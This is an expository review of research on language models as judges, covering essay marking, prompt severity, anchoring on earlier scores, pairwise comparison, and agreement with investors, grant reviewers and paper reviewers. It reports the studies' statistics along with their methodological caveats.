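Two closer tests of GPT-4.1 gave different results. On one creative piece, its average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score. The probabilities it gave to a 4 or a 5 were almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. If the model were moving its score towards the earlier one, 1.0 should have lowered the new score more than 3.9 did. On one summary, by contrast, each extra point on the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27.

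The judges didn't know that the earlier scores were random, and a low score from a previous judge is normally some evidence of a weak text, so a small reduction might be rational. But that doesn't explain the result on the creative piece, since a 1.0 is much stronger evidence of a weak text than a 3.9.

Telling the judge to ignore the history did not work reliably. On the summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 without a warning and by 0.46 with one. Asking it to reason step by step increased the fall to 0.63. The warning worked better in a separate test, where GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages by whether they followed the rules. A false earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the label. It is safer to leave the history out, which an author can do by submitting each draft in a new conversation without mentioning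 earlier scores.

### Asking for harshness

People who distrust a model's praise often ask it to be harsh. Overton tried this in *LLM-as-a-Judge* with gpt-oss-120b, which was rating short explanations written by four models. Under the original prompt, average coherence scores ranged only from 4.84 to 4.89 out of 5. After Overton added three instructions to act as a "harsh but fair" evaluator, the averages ranged from 3.63 to 4.50.

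Overton takes the wider spread as a sign that the judge was drawing sharper distinctions, but more than three quarters of the new range comes from one model, gpt-oss, which was also the judge. The other three averaged between 4.31 and 4.50, while gpt-oss fell from 4.86 to 3.63, below a model that Overton had included as a weak performer. Its explanations may really have been less coherent, or the harsh prompt may have made it react oddly to its own writing. Overton didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so we can't tell from these results. Harshness also doesn't always spread scores, since the scores for relevance stayed at almost exactly 5 for every model.

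These invented scores for five essays show why spread alone isn't enough.

| Essay | Experts | Neutral prompt | Harsh prompt 1 | Harsh prompt 2 | Harsh prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| E | 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| *Average* | *5.4* | *7.6* | *5.6* | *5.0* | *5.0* |
| *Rank correlation with experts* | | *0.58* | *0.58* | *0.90* | *0.30* |

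The first harsh prompt subtracts two points from every essay's score and adds no information. The second and third produce the same five scores in a different order, so their averages and spreads are identical. The second prompt separates essays that had tied under the neutral prompt, and mostly puts them in the right order. The third also separates them, but its ranking is worse than the neutral prompt's.

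Harsh prompts are therefore most promising when neutral prompts produce scores that bunch near the top of the scale and the model can detect differences that those scores hide. Models can plausibly detect such differences, because there is evidence that their comments and activations contain information missing from their scores. Testing whether a particular harsh prompt helps requires work with expert ratings or another criterion to compare the scores against, and enough of it that a better ranking is unlikely to be luck.

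Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Beyond Consensus*, using six small and mid-sized judges on 600 Korean essays. Human markers had given the essays an average of 3.49 out of 5.

| Prompt | Average score | Rank correlation with human scores | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2.73 | 0.499 | 0.97 |
| Neutral | 3.35 | 0.504 | 0.64 |
| Lenient | 3.57 | 0.478 | 0.58 |

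The strict prompt lowered the average score by 0.61 points without improving the ranking. Three of the six judges ranked the essays slightly better with it and three slightly worse. The lenient prompt produced the worst ranking of the three, but a tester who looked only at the size of the errors would have chosen it because its typical error was the smallest. That was mainly because the human markers were fairly generous.

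Song and colleagues also had strict and lenient versions of the same judge exchange arguments and revise their scores. The judges' final average was 2.90, closer to the strict judge's score than to the lenient one's, and the rank correlation fell to 0.42. An author who asks a harsh critic and a kind one to debate may therefore get a verdict that is neither balanced nor more accurate.

A prompt can make a judge stricter without mentioning strictness. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges checked answers that were either right or wrong. Replacing a basic prompt with a long, detailed one lowered their leniency rate from 81% to 52%. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the prompt mainly changed which mistakes they made.

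Harsh comments need a separate check, because asking for harshness shows the model what the user wants to hear, much as "I really dislike the argument" did in Sharma and colleagues' experiment. An author can use the same prompt on a piece that experts admire. If the criticism is just as damning, its severity came from the prompt.

### If every score is too high by the same amount

Flattery doesn't necessarily make scores useless. In the example of the six pitches, Judge Y scored every pitch three points higher than Judge X did, but the order stayed the same. Likewise, a constant bonus wouldn't change an author's conclusion about which of two drafts is better, provided the author submitted both with the same framing.

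The founder with one plan has a harder problem, because the plan might deserve its 8, or it might deserve a 6 and have received two extra points. The founder can estimate the bias by submitting other plans, including some that investors turned down, with the same prompt in separate conversations. If most of the rejected plans also get an 8, the score doesn't give the founder a reason to quit a job.

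The bias also has to be constant, and often it isn't. On a scale that stops at 10, adding three points turns 6, 7, 8 and 9 into 9, 10, 10 and 10, so the best three plans tie. Judges can also overrate weak work and underrate strong work. Sunkavalli found that models marking Brazilian exam essays out of 1,000 averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Noise in the human scores would produce some of that pattern even with an unbiased judge. Narrowing the gaps between essays' scores doesn't reorder the essays by itself, but it makes random variation more likely to.

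Framing creates a further problem when it differs between applicants. If one founder writes "I have committed my savings to this" and another sends only the plan, any increase in score for commitment goes only to the first founder and can reverse the ranking. A fund can reduce this risk by removing personal appeals, names and earlier verdicts before the evaluator sees the plans, unless it wants those details to be judged.

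## Agreement with human markers on essays

Researchers have compared computers' essay scores with human marks since 1966, when a system called Project Essay Grade predicted marks from features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. No other kind of subjective work has such a long record of these comparisons, and several public collections of essays include marks from trained people. Most recent studies report quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that depends on how severely each marker scores the essays as well as how they rank them.

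### Sixty-five studies with no typical result

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Of these, 38 reported kappa values, which ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Most were above 0.30, but they didn't cluster around any one level, and many fell below 0.70, a common benchmark for automated scoring. Another 22 studies reported correlations, from 0.05 to 0.91. Li and colleagues didn't calculate an overall average because the studies reported their results in such different ways.

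Reported agreement between language models and human markers may vary so widely for several reasons. The writers ranged from primary-school pupils to postgraduates, and the essays were in seven languages. Teams used different models, prompts and rubrics, and the human marks varied in quality. Some teams published an average over many settings, while others published only their best result. A team that tries dozens of settings on the same essays will get some high kappas by chance, so the top of the range is a poor guide to what a teacher should expect.

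Results could vary almost as widely within a single study. In one, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the essays. In another, the correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.83 depending on the model. Most of the 65 studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are long out of date.

### Twelve judges on the same essays

Sunkavalli avoided many of these problems by having twelve models mark the same essays with the same instructions. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analyses before the main data collection. The audit used 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 American school essays from the ASAP collection. Each model marked each essay three times, except for one that became unavailable before it could mark the American essays. Model fees totalled about $460.

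On the Brazilian essays, all twelve judges' scores had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores. The judges differed far more in severity. On the 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human score and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below it, though their correlations were similar, at 0.50 and 0.53. The human scores came from online correction services, which published one score per essay and didn't identify the marker. These scores are therefore weak evidence that a judge is harsher than people, but this doesn't affect the 219-point gap between the two judges.

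The ASAP essays allow a fairer comparison because two trained people marked each one. The two markers' averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. The judges did much better at ranking the essays. The best judge for each set of essays had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.69 with the first marker, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the second. On one set, one judge's ranking was slightly closer to the first marker's than the second marker's was.

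Severity also changed whenever a new version of a model replaced an old one, as this table for the Brazilian essays shows.

| Change of model | Change in average score | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
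| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Sonnet 4.6 ranked the essays slightly better than Sonnet 4.5, with a correlation of 0.53 instead of 0.51, but its kappa was lower because it marked more harshly. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next would think its pupils' writing had got much worse.

Two of the audit's hypotheses failed. New versions clearly changed kappa in four of the five cases, whereas Sunkavalli had predicted that they would change severity but not kappa, so that a school monitoring only agreement would notice nothing. The audit also did not support the hypothesis that differences in severity distort the ranking of judges by kappa. Correcting each judge's severity made 16 pairs of judges swap places, but the largest swap involved a difference of only 0.029, and randomly shuffled corrections could produce differences of up to 0.107.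 The test could have missed distortions smaller than about 0.11, so it rules out only large ones.

The audit leaves open whether the judges show more halo than people do. Halo is a marker's tendency to let an overall impression influence separate marks for, say, organisation and spelling. The planned analysis compared the judges' marks on the Brazilian essays with people's marks on the American ones, and the judges seemed to show at least as much halo as people. Sunkavalli then had the judges give separate marks to the same American essays, and no judge showed more halo than the worse of the two human markers. In a test of six cheap models, asking for each mark in a separate request roughly halved the halo.

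### Why repeated marking didn't help much

Nine of the twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. Running the same judge again reduces only the variation between runs, which made up 7.8% of the variance in the Brazilian scores. Differences in severity made up 16.7%, and judges' disagreements about particular essays another 14.3%.

Sunkavalli checked accuracy on the American essays by comparing the best judge's typical error with the typical gap between the two trained markers. Even with three runs averaged, the judge's error was larger than the gap on three of the four sets. On one of these, which had a 12-point scale, the error was 3.54 points and the gap was 1.88. On the fourth set, made up of long narratives, the error was slightly smaller than the gap, at 2.63 points against 2.74.

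Averaging the marks of different models wouldn't have removed the severity either, because eleven of the twelve judges marked the Brazilian essays more harshly than the correction services did. The average of all twelve was about 88 points too low.

### What the anchor essays repaired

A school can calibrate a judge using anchor essays, which a person has already marked. The judge marks the anchors too, and the school subtracts the average gap between the judge's marks and the human ones from the judge's later marks. Sunkavalli tested this on Brazilian essays that weren't among the anchors. The judges' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Adjusting the spread of the marks as well as their average reduced the error to 154.

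The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so a judge that gave every essay the average human score would have a typical error of about 180. The average judge did worse than this without calibration and moderately better with it, which is about what a correlation of 0.5 allows. Some of the remaining error must come from the human scores, since each essay had only one human score.

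The anchors therefore corrected averages better than individual students' scores. Calibrating Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately reduced the false 133-point decline to almost zero. But with a pass mark of 600 and Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges, 56% of all the essays passed on the human score and failed on the judge's score before calibration. With 100 anchors this fell to 10%, but another 16% now failed on the human score and passed on the judge's. About a quarter of the essays were still misclassified, and Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the audit should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

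Anchors can also show that a model has changed. Marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was usually enough to detect four of the five changes in the table. The fifth, a 19-point change in Opus, took about 100 essays to detect.

### Short essays and spelling mistakes

In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) looked at which essays people and models disagree about. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, and Meta's Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, on 3,352 ASAP essays and 1,917 essays by undergraduates learning English.

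On the ASAP essays, the two human markers had a kappa of 0.72 with each other, and no model reached 0.30 with them. The highest kappa for any model on the learners' essays was 0.34. Newer models weren't consistently better than older ones. Marks with a low kappa can still be related to quality, and Llama 3's correlation with the human marks reached 0.57 on one ASAP set. The models' comments also had more praise for the essays they gave higher marks.

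The models gave higher marks than people did to short, undeveloped essays and lower marks to long, well-developed ones with small language errors. Mathew and colleagues read some of the essays with the largest disagreements and found that the models often gave weak essays some credit for addressing the question and took marks off strong essays for slips that people had overlooked. Every essay with the top human mark contained at least one error that checking software could detect, most often in spelling.

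Noise in the human marks could explain some of this pattern. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli sorted essays by one person's mark and compared the judges' marks with the other person's. The judges still narrowed the range on the two ASAP sets that Mathew and colleagues had used. They didn't narrow it on a third set, and they widened it on a fourth.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) separately supports the finding about language errors. It found that open models often marked grammar and writing conventions more harshly than people did. Neither study changed the errors and left the rest of an essay alone. To measure the effect of errors properly, someone would need to correct the spelling in a set of essays and have people and models mark both versions.

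University essays show almost the opposite pattern for length. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from a project led by the University of Cambridge, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The models gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary or more complex sentences, while the examiners' marks were almost unrelated to these features. A moderate preference for length in the models could explain both results. In the ASAP essays, higher human marks went with much longer essays, so compared with the human marking, the same preference would look too weak there and too strong in the university essays.

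### Choosing the better of two pieces

Comparing essays in pairs removes the problem of severity, because a harsh judge and a generous one can pick the same winner. Software can then combine many choices into a scale. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

log-odds that A beats B = quality of A − quality of B,

and finds the quality values that best fit all the choices. Schools call this approach comparative judgement.

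No More Marking sells comparative-judgement assessments to schools and advertises how well its AI agrees with teachers, so it has a commercial interest in the results below. It first asked models to mark each piece separately, but gave up because the models made baffling errors and often disagreed with the human consensus. In an early trial of pairwise judging, Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared stories by ten-year-olds, and 23% of its 398 choices changed when the two stories swapped places. Human judges show almost no such bias, choosing the left-hand piece in 51% of 37 million decisions.

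The company then changed its approach. Cheaper models made it affordable to have each piece judged many times, and No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) credits this repetition with weeding out inconsistent and biased choices. In a March 2025 trial reported by Schools Week, 5,251 pupils from 44 schools wrote a short piece about improving the environment. The AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions, whereas people had agreed with each other 87% of the time in the company's previous assessment for the same age group.

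No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes a much larger assessment, with about 70,000 pieces by pupils aged 11 to 14 in 177 schools. Teachers made 133,983 decisions, and the AI agreed with 83% of them. Half of the disagreements were over pieces no more than 15 points apart, on a scale from about 300 to 700. Only 324 disagreements, or 0.24% of all decisions, involved a gap of more than 80 points.

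These gaps are less reassuring than they look. Most of the schools used nine AI judgements for every human one, so the scale used to measure the disagreements was based mainly on the AI's own judgements. The company also reviewed the largest disagreements itself and attributed all of them to human error. It does acknowledge that the software that transcribes pupils' handwriting before judging sometimes improves what they wrote.

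A better test uses marks that the AI had no part in. About 23,000 of the pupils in an October assessment of seven- and eight-year-olds had taken a similar one in February, which only people had judged. According to No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects*, the October results correlated highly with the February ones, whether people or the AI had judged the October work. Human comparative judgement routinely gives correlations of 0.7 or more between one assessment and the next, while the company's earlier trial of pointwise AI marking gave only 0.5. That trial was separate, so the models and pupils may have differed as well as the format. The AI agreed with teachers less often about history essays, 77% of the time.

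The 83% figure can't be compared directly with the correlations from other studies. If two sets of scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, they put a randomly chosen pair in the same order with probability

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

By this formula, the best pointwise judges in Sunkavalli's audit would agree with an ASAP marker on roughly 67% to 74% of pairs, and the second human marker on 71% to 78%. No More Marking's AI agrees more often than that, but so do its teachers, at 87%, perhaps because the company's pairs differ more in quality. In both the audit and the company's data, the AI is usually a few points behind a second person, so the company's high figure isn't strong evidence that comparison produces better rankings.

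### Models, format, rubric or markers

The choice of model has a large effect on severity and a smaller one on ranking. Sunkavalli tested twelve judges, from the cheapest to the most expensive, and their correlations lay within 0.09 of one another. Kucia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B agreed with people better than Llama 3.1 405B did. OpRaise tested three models that were current in spring 2026. The models agreed with one another (kappa above 0.74 for each pair) better than their combined marks agreed with the examiners' (kappa of 0.33 to 0.61, depending on the university).

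The scoring format clearly affects kappa. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* cites an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B's kappa on English learners' essays was 0.021 with pointwise scoring and 0.633 with comparisons. Kappa doesn't show whether the model ranked the essays better or its scores just moved to the right part of the scale. For academic papers, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparison did better because of where it placed the scores on the scale, and that this advantage disappeared after recalibration.

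The evidence from law is more favourable to comparison. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes an experiment with answers written at three levels of quality. Practising attorneys recovered the order almost perfectly when they compared answers, but barely at all when they scored them against a rubric. GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' rankings better when it compared answers. But the review also cites a study of US exams in which comparing answers using a rubric worked no better than scoring them with one. Comparison probably improves the ranking of some kinds of work, but how much it helps with essays is still uncertain.

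A more detailed rubric doesn't always help. When Kucia and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, the full rubric raised its kappa from 0.53 to 0.60 when it gave one overall mark, but lowered its kappa from 0.32 to 0.24 when it gave six separate marks on a different collection of essays. In Sunkavalli's audit, asking for one overall mark instead of five changed some judges' severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. A calibration therefore applies only to the rubric and format that the school used to make it.

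Unreliable human marks also limit the correlation a model can reach, as the attenuation formula showed. *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared models with the average mark from about five teachers per essay, which is more reliable than a single teacher's mark. OpenAI's o1-preview reached a correlation of 0.74 with these averages, though it marked generously. Because the study used only 20 essays, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.89.

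Differences between universities are harder to interpret. The models' combined marks fell in the same degree class as the examiners' for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of those from Nottingham and 35% of those from Manchester Metropolitan. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspect that this is because the range of grades was narrowest at Cambridge. A narrow range could explain why more classes matched, but it normally lowers the rank correlation between two sets of marks, and Cambridge also had the highest rank correlation, at 0.65. Cambridge's essays all came from supervised exams and Manchester Metropolitan's were all coursework, so the type of assessment may matter more.

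The clearest case of unreliable human marks comes from a Durham University study, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026). Five experienced markers graded 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054. The combined marks of five models had a correlation of 0.088 with the markers' average. By the attenuation formula, a perfect evaluator could have reached a correlation of about 0.47 with that average, but this limit is very uncertain because the true agreement between markers could be zero.

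Yeadon and colleagues then put five more scripts in the prompt, with the marks people had given them. The models' average error fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2, well below the average gap of 6.8 between two human markers, but the correlation was still only 0.03. The examples had brought the models' marks into the range that Durham's markers usually give, but the models were no better at identifying which essays deserved higher marks.

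Three of the same models did far better on scientific plots, where their correlations with human marks were between 0.84 and 0.91. A good plot has features that markers can easily agree on, such as correct axes, units and labels. So the models' failure on the essays doesn't reflect a general inability to judge students' work. The essay markers agreed so little that there may have been hardly any shared standard for the models to match.

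## Agreement with experts on business ideas, proposals and papers

Investors often disagree sharply with each other about the same piece of work, and so do academic reviewers. A model's agreement with these experts therefore has to be compared with how well another expert would agree with them.

### A panel of investors

In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) compared GPT-3.5, now long obsolete, with the judges of a business school's start-up competition. The school supplied 731 plans from ten rounds, and the researchers used the 138 that founders had written entirely as text. Three to five investors had scored each plan in ten categories. GPT-3.5 scored each plan three times with the same rubric, and the researchers averaged the scores.

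The model's scores correlated at 0.52 with the investors' average. The correlation held for plans submitted before and after the end of the model's training data, which is evidence against leakage. Agreement was strongest on financials (0.57) and the team (0.46) and weakest on innovation (0.21), customer need (0.24) and investment potential (0.25), possibly because a plan states its financial projections, while judging its originality requires knowing what else is on the market.

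Texas McCombs' *Need a Business Plan?*, an article from Ketkar's business school, reports that GPT's scores correlated more strongly with the investors' average than the investors' scores did with one another. That is true, but it compares the model with an average and each investor with other individual investors. Csaszar and colleagues make the same comparison in a footnote, using a measure of agreement called the intraclass correlation. This correlation was 0.51 between the model and the average, and 0.25 between individual investors.

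The attenuation formula gives a fairer comparison. If single investors have a reliability of 0.25, the average of about four has a reliability of 0.57, and one more investor should correlate with that average at 0.38. GPT-3.5's 0.52 is still higher, but its lead is about half as large as it first appears. With 138 plans, the model's true correlation could be from about 0.39 to 0.63, and the investors' 0.25 is uncertain too. GPT-3.5 probably matched the panel better than another investor would have, partly because the investors agreed so little with each other.

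The article also quotes Ketkar as saying that AI was better at predicting which plan would ultimately succeed. If Ketkar means success in business, this comparison can't support the claim, because it measured predictions against the judges' scores. The team's pre-registration, *AI and strategic decision-making (generation experiment)* (2023), covers a companion experiment on writing plans but not this one, so it doesn't show how many prompts or statistics the team tried here.

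### Pooling many verdicts

In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had language models compare business models in pairs and pick the one more likely to succeed. Their first study used 60 AI-generated business models, and their second used 60 that people had entered in a competition. They used older language models from five companies and varied the prompts and the roles assigned to them, such as founder or investor.

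Single verdicts often changed with the order in which the options were presented. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* reports how often each evaluator picked the same winner after the two business models swapped places. The rate ranged from 29.9% for GPT-3.5 to 80.9% for GPT-4 Turbo reasoning step by step, where random choice would give 50%. In about seven out of ten comparisons, GPT-3.5 picked the same position both times, regardless of which business model was there.

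Pooling all the verdicts brought them much closer to the experts' judgements. The pooled results had a correlation of about 0.67 with the experts' in both studies, although the rank correlation was only 0.46 in the first and 0.72 in the second. The pooled evaluator and the experts picked the same winner in five of ten industries in the first study and four of ten in the second. With an average of six business models per industry, random guessing would pick the experts' winner in one or two of the ten.

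A formula shows when pooling helps. Suppose that each of *k* judges has a correlation of *a* with the experts' average and a correlation of *c* with every other judge. If their scores are equally spread out, the correlation between their average and the experts' is

a√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c),

which can never exceed a/√c. Take judges who each correlate at 0.4 with the experts. If they correlate at 0.6 with one another, five of them together reach 0.49, and no number of them can exceed 0.52. If they correlate at only 0.3 with one another, five reach 0.60 and the limit is 0.73.

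More judges therefore help only to the extent that their errors differ. Doshi and colleagues found that mixing models, roles and prompts helped modestly, while adding judgements helped more. That makes sense because the evaluators' choices depended so much on the order of the options, and a preference for the first option cancels out when each pair appears in both orders. Averaging may help less with newer models. The three that OpRaise tested on university essays agreed with one another better than with the examiners, so averaging their judgements would leave much of their shared error.

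*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that pooled forecasts of venture outcomes did not beat the best single model's. But the researchers knew which model was best only after seeing the outcomes, so someone who doesn't know which model to trust may still do better with a pool than with a model picked at random.

### Whose judgement should a model predict?

Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* that many disagreements between experts reflect different standards, and that a model should learn to predict each expert's judgements separately. Averaging the experts' judgements cancels out their disagreements as if they were errors.

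One dataset has 307 product ideas that AI systems generated from patents in language processing, computer science and materials chemistry. Experts with at least five years' experience in the field gave the ideas 3,109 scores on six criteria. Agreement on exact scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was often close to zero. For the language-processing ideas, it was −0.23 on whether users needed the product and −0.03 on whether the technology would work. It was higher on market size, at 0.48.

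Low alpha doesn't prove that the experts preferred different ideas, because alpha, like kappa, depends on how harshly each expert scores. Hirota and colleagues therefore listed the ideas each expert had scored above that expert's own median, and measured how much two experts' lists overlapped. They found more agreement this way and concluded that the experts shared some idea of which products were strong. However, chance agreement gives different values on the two measures. Two experts scoring at random would have an alpha of about 0, but their lists would overlap by about a third if each contained half of the ideas.

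The team then gave judges examples of earlier scores. An "aggregate" judge got scores from other experts, and a "personalised" judge got scores from the expert it had to predict. The examples always came from other patents. The table shows alpha for GPT-5 mini and, for the Qwen3 judges in the main experiment, the share of each expert's top half that the judge also placed in its top half. Guessing would give an alpha of about 0 and a share of about 50%.

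| Criterion | Alpha, aggregate | Alpha, personalised | Top half, aggregate | Top half, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | −0.08 | 0.08 | 59% | 64% |
| Technical validity | −0.04 | −0.01 | 46% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | 0.24 | 0.23 | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | −0.03 | −0.12 | 66% | 64% |
| User need | 0.19 | 0.40 | 61% | 62% |
| Market size | 0.05 | 0.26 | 49% | 67% |

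Some of the improvement in alpha could come from learning how harsh an expert is. But harshness doesn't affect which ideas are in an expert's top half, and the personalised judges were still clearly better at picking those ideas on technical validity and market size. They seem to have learned something about those experts' preferences. On innovativeness, where the experts agreed relatively well, other people's scores were a better guide than the expert's own. Even with personal examples, GPT-5 mini's alpha was close to zero or negative on three of the six criteria.

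One idea took a patented method of customising software and applied it to electronic medical records. The expert and the personalised judge both gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness, and the personalised judge called it a known use in healthcare. The aggregate judge described the idea in much the same way but gave it 4. Hirota and colleagues object that a pooled standard like this may not be one that any expert holds.

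If they are right, "this idea is good" is incomplete until someone says by whose standard. But their experiment doesn't show that averages are a poor measure of quality, because they scored every judge on how well it predicted individual experts. This favoured judges that had seen the same expert's earlier scores. A competition panel or an investment committee needs to predict the view its members share, which is what averaging brings out.

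A founder preparing to meet one particular investor might want the personalised judge, while the shared view is more useful to one deciding whether to quit a job. Personalising a judge also copies the expert's mistakes. If an investor always underrates products for older customers, a model that predicts this investor perfectly will underrate them too.

### Market reports and scores that bunch together

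In *MARGEN*, Koshkin, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write market research reports from Amazon sales data. The same model judged 20 of the finished reports. When it scored them one at a time on a scale from 1 to 10, all the scores fell between about 6.5 and 8.25. It also compared the reports in pairs, several times per pair, which gave each report a second score, its average result against the others.

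The pairwise scores correlated at about 0.6 with the average scores of two human reviewers. With 20 reports, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The model's pairwise and pointwise scores correlated at only 0.43, so the choice of format changed which reports looked best. Koshkin and colleagues adopted the pairwise scores because they thought the pointwise scores, which were bunched together, might hide differences in quality.

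As with essays, bunched scores are a problem only because random variation can more easily reorder the reports. Each pairwise score averaged at least 19 verdicts, which reduces that variation, so some of the advantage of pairwise scoring may come from averaging rather than from comparison.

The system also used the model to review drafts during writing, and the model's scores for clarity and layout reached 10 within three rounds of revision. Koshkin and colleagues suspected that the model might score later drafts higher just because they were later. They had it compare drafts without telling it which came later, and it still rated the later ones better. This rules out that explanation, but the drafts had been revised in response to the same model's reviews. The team also inspected the drafts themselves and found the later ones better, which is stronger evidence.

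### Research proposals and grant applications

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) built *IdeaScientist*, a system that writes machine-learning research proposals, and relied on language models to score the proposals. To check the scores, they had two experts rate 50 proposals from nine AI systems. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with each other. The best three of five model judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, which they describe as comparable to the agreement between the two experts.

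That makes the judges look slightly better than they are. If one expert's reliability is 0.56, the average of two has a reliability of 2 × 0.56 / 1.56, or 0.72. The expected correlation between that average and a third, equally good expert is √(0.56 × 0.72), or 0.63. All three judges fell short of this by 0.04 to 0.12, but with 50 proposals a gap of that size could easily be chance. Reporting the best three of five judges also makes the result look a little better than a typical judge's would.

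Thelwall, Pride and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), using 2,267 real applications to two British research councils. The applications were confidential, so the team could use only models that ran inside a secure system. The best of these was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is much weaker than the leading models. It scored each application ten times with varied prompts. It was given only the sections on the project's vision and approach, while the human reviewers had the whole application.

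Thelwall and colleagues found that Gemma agreed with individual reviewers less than the reviewers agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.24 between pairs of reviewers. Gemma's average scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average, but this isn't directly comparable with the 0.24, which is between individual reviewers.

The table compares the three studies that measured agreement with a panel's average. The last two columns use the attenuation formula, with an average of 3.9 investors per plan and an assumed three reviewers per grant application.

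| Work | Between two experts | Model with the experts' average | Expected for one more expert | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business plans | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Research proposals | 0.56 | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Grant applications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the table, is the only one that did better than another expert would be expected to do. The experts, the work and the information available all differed across the comparisons, so this result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 is the best judge.

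Gemma agreed less with the funding panels, which scored the shortlisted applications. Its correlation with individual panel members averaged 0.14, compared with 0.38 between two members. The panel members had all seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which would have brought their scores closer together. The shortlist also left out the weakest applications, which are usually the easiest to rank.

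If the reviewers' average correctly ranks two applications, Gemma would pick the better one 57% to 61% of the time. Thelwall and colleagues think such scores might help identify the weakest applications or replace one of several reviewers, but not the panel.

More text doesn't necessarily improve the scores. Thelwall and colleagues cite a test of the same model on 142 Swedish medical applications from 1994. The rank correlation between its scores and the experts' was 0.33 when it saw only the title and summary, and 0.24 when it saw the full text. The sample is too small to show that the full text reduced agreement, but the result gives no sign that the model used the extra detail well.

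### Good papers and outstanding papers

Models are better at separating accepted papers from rejected ones than at identifying the best of the accepted ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third selected for talks, which are given to very few papers. The three groups covered similar topics, and the models had no web access. The table shows the median ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10.

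| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers clearly higher than rejected ones, but none clearly distinguished talks from posters. The human reviewers did, but they had two advantages. The conference based its decisions on their ratings, so some agreement between the two was inevitable. Each human figure was also an average of several reviews, while each model reviewed a paper once and gave most papers one of a few scores. Averaging several reviews from a model might reveal differences that don't show up in a single rating.

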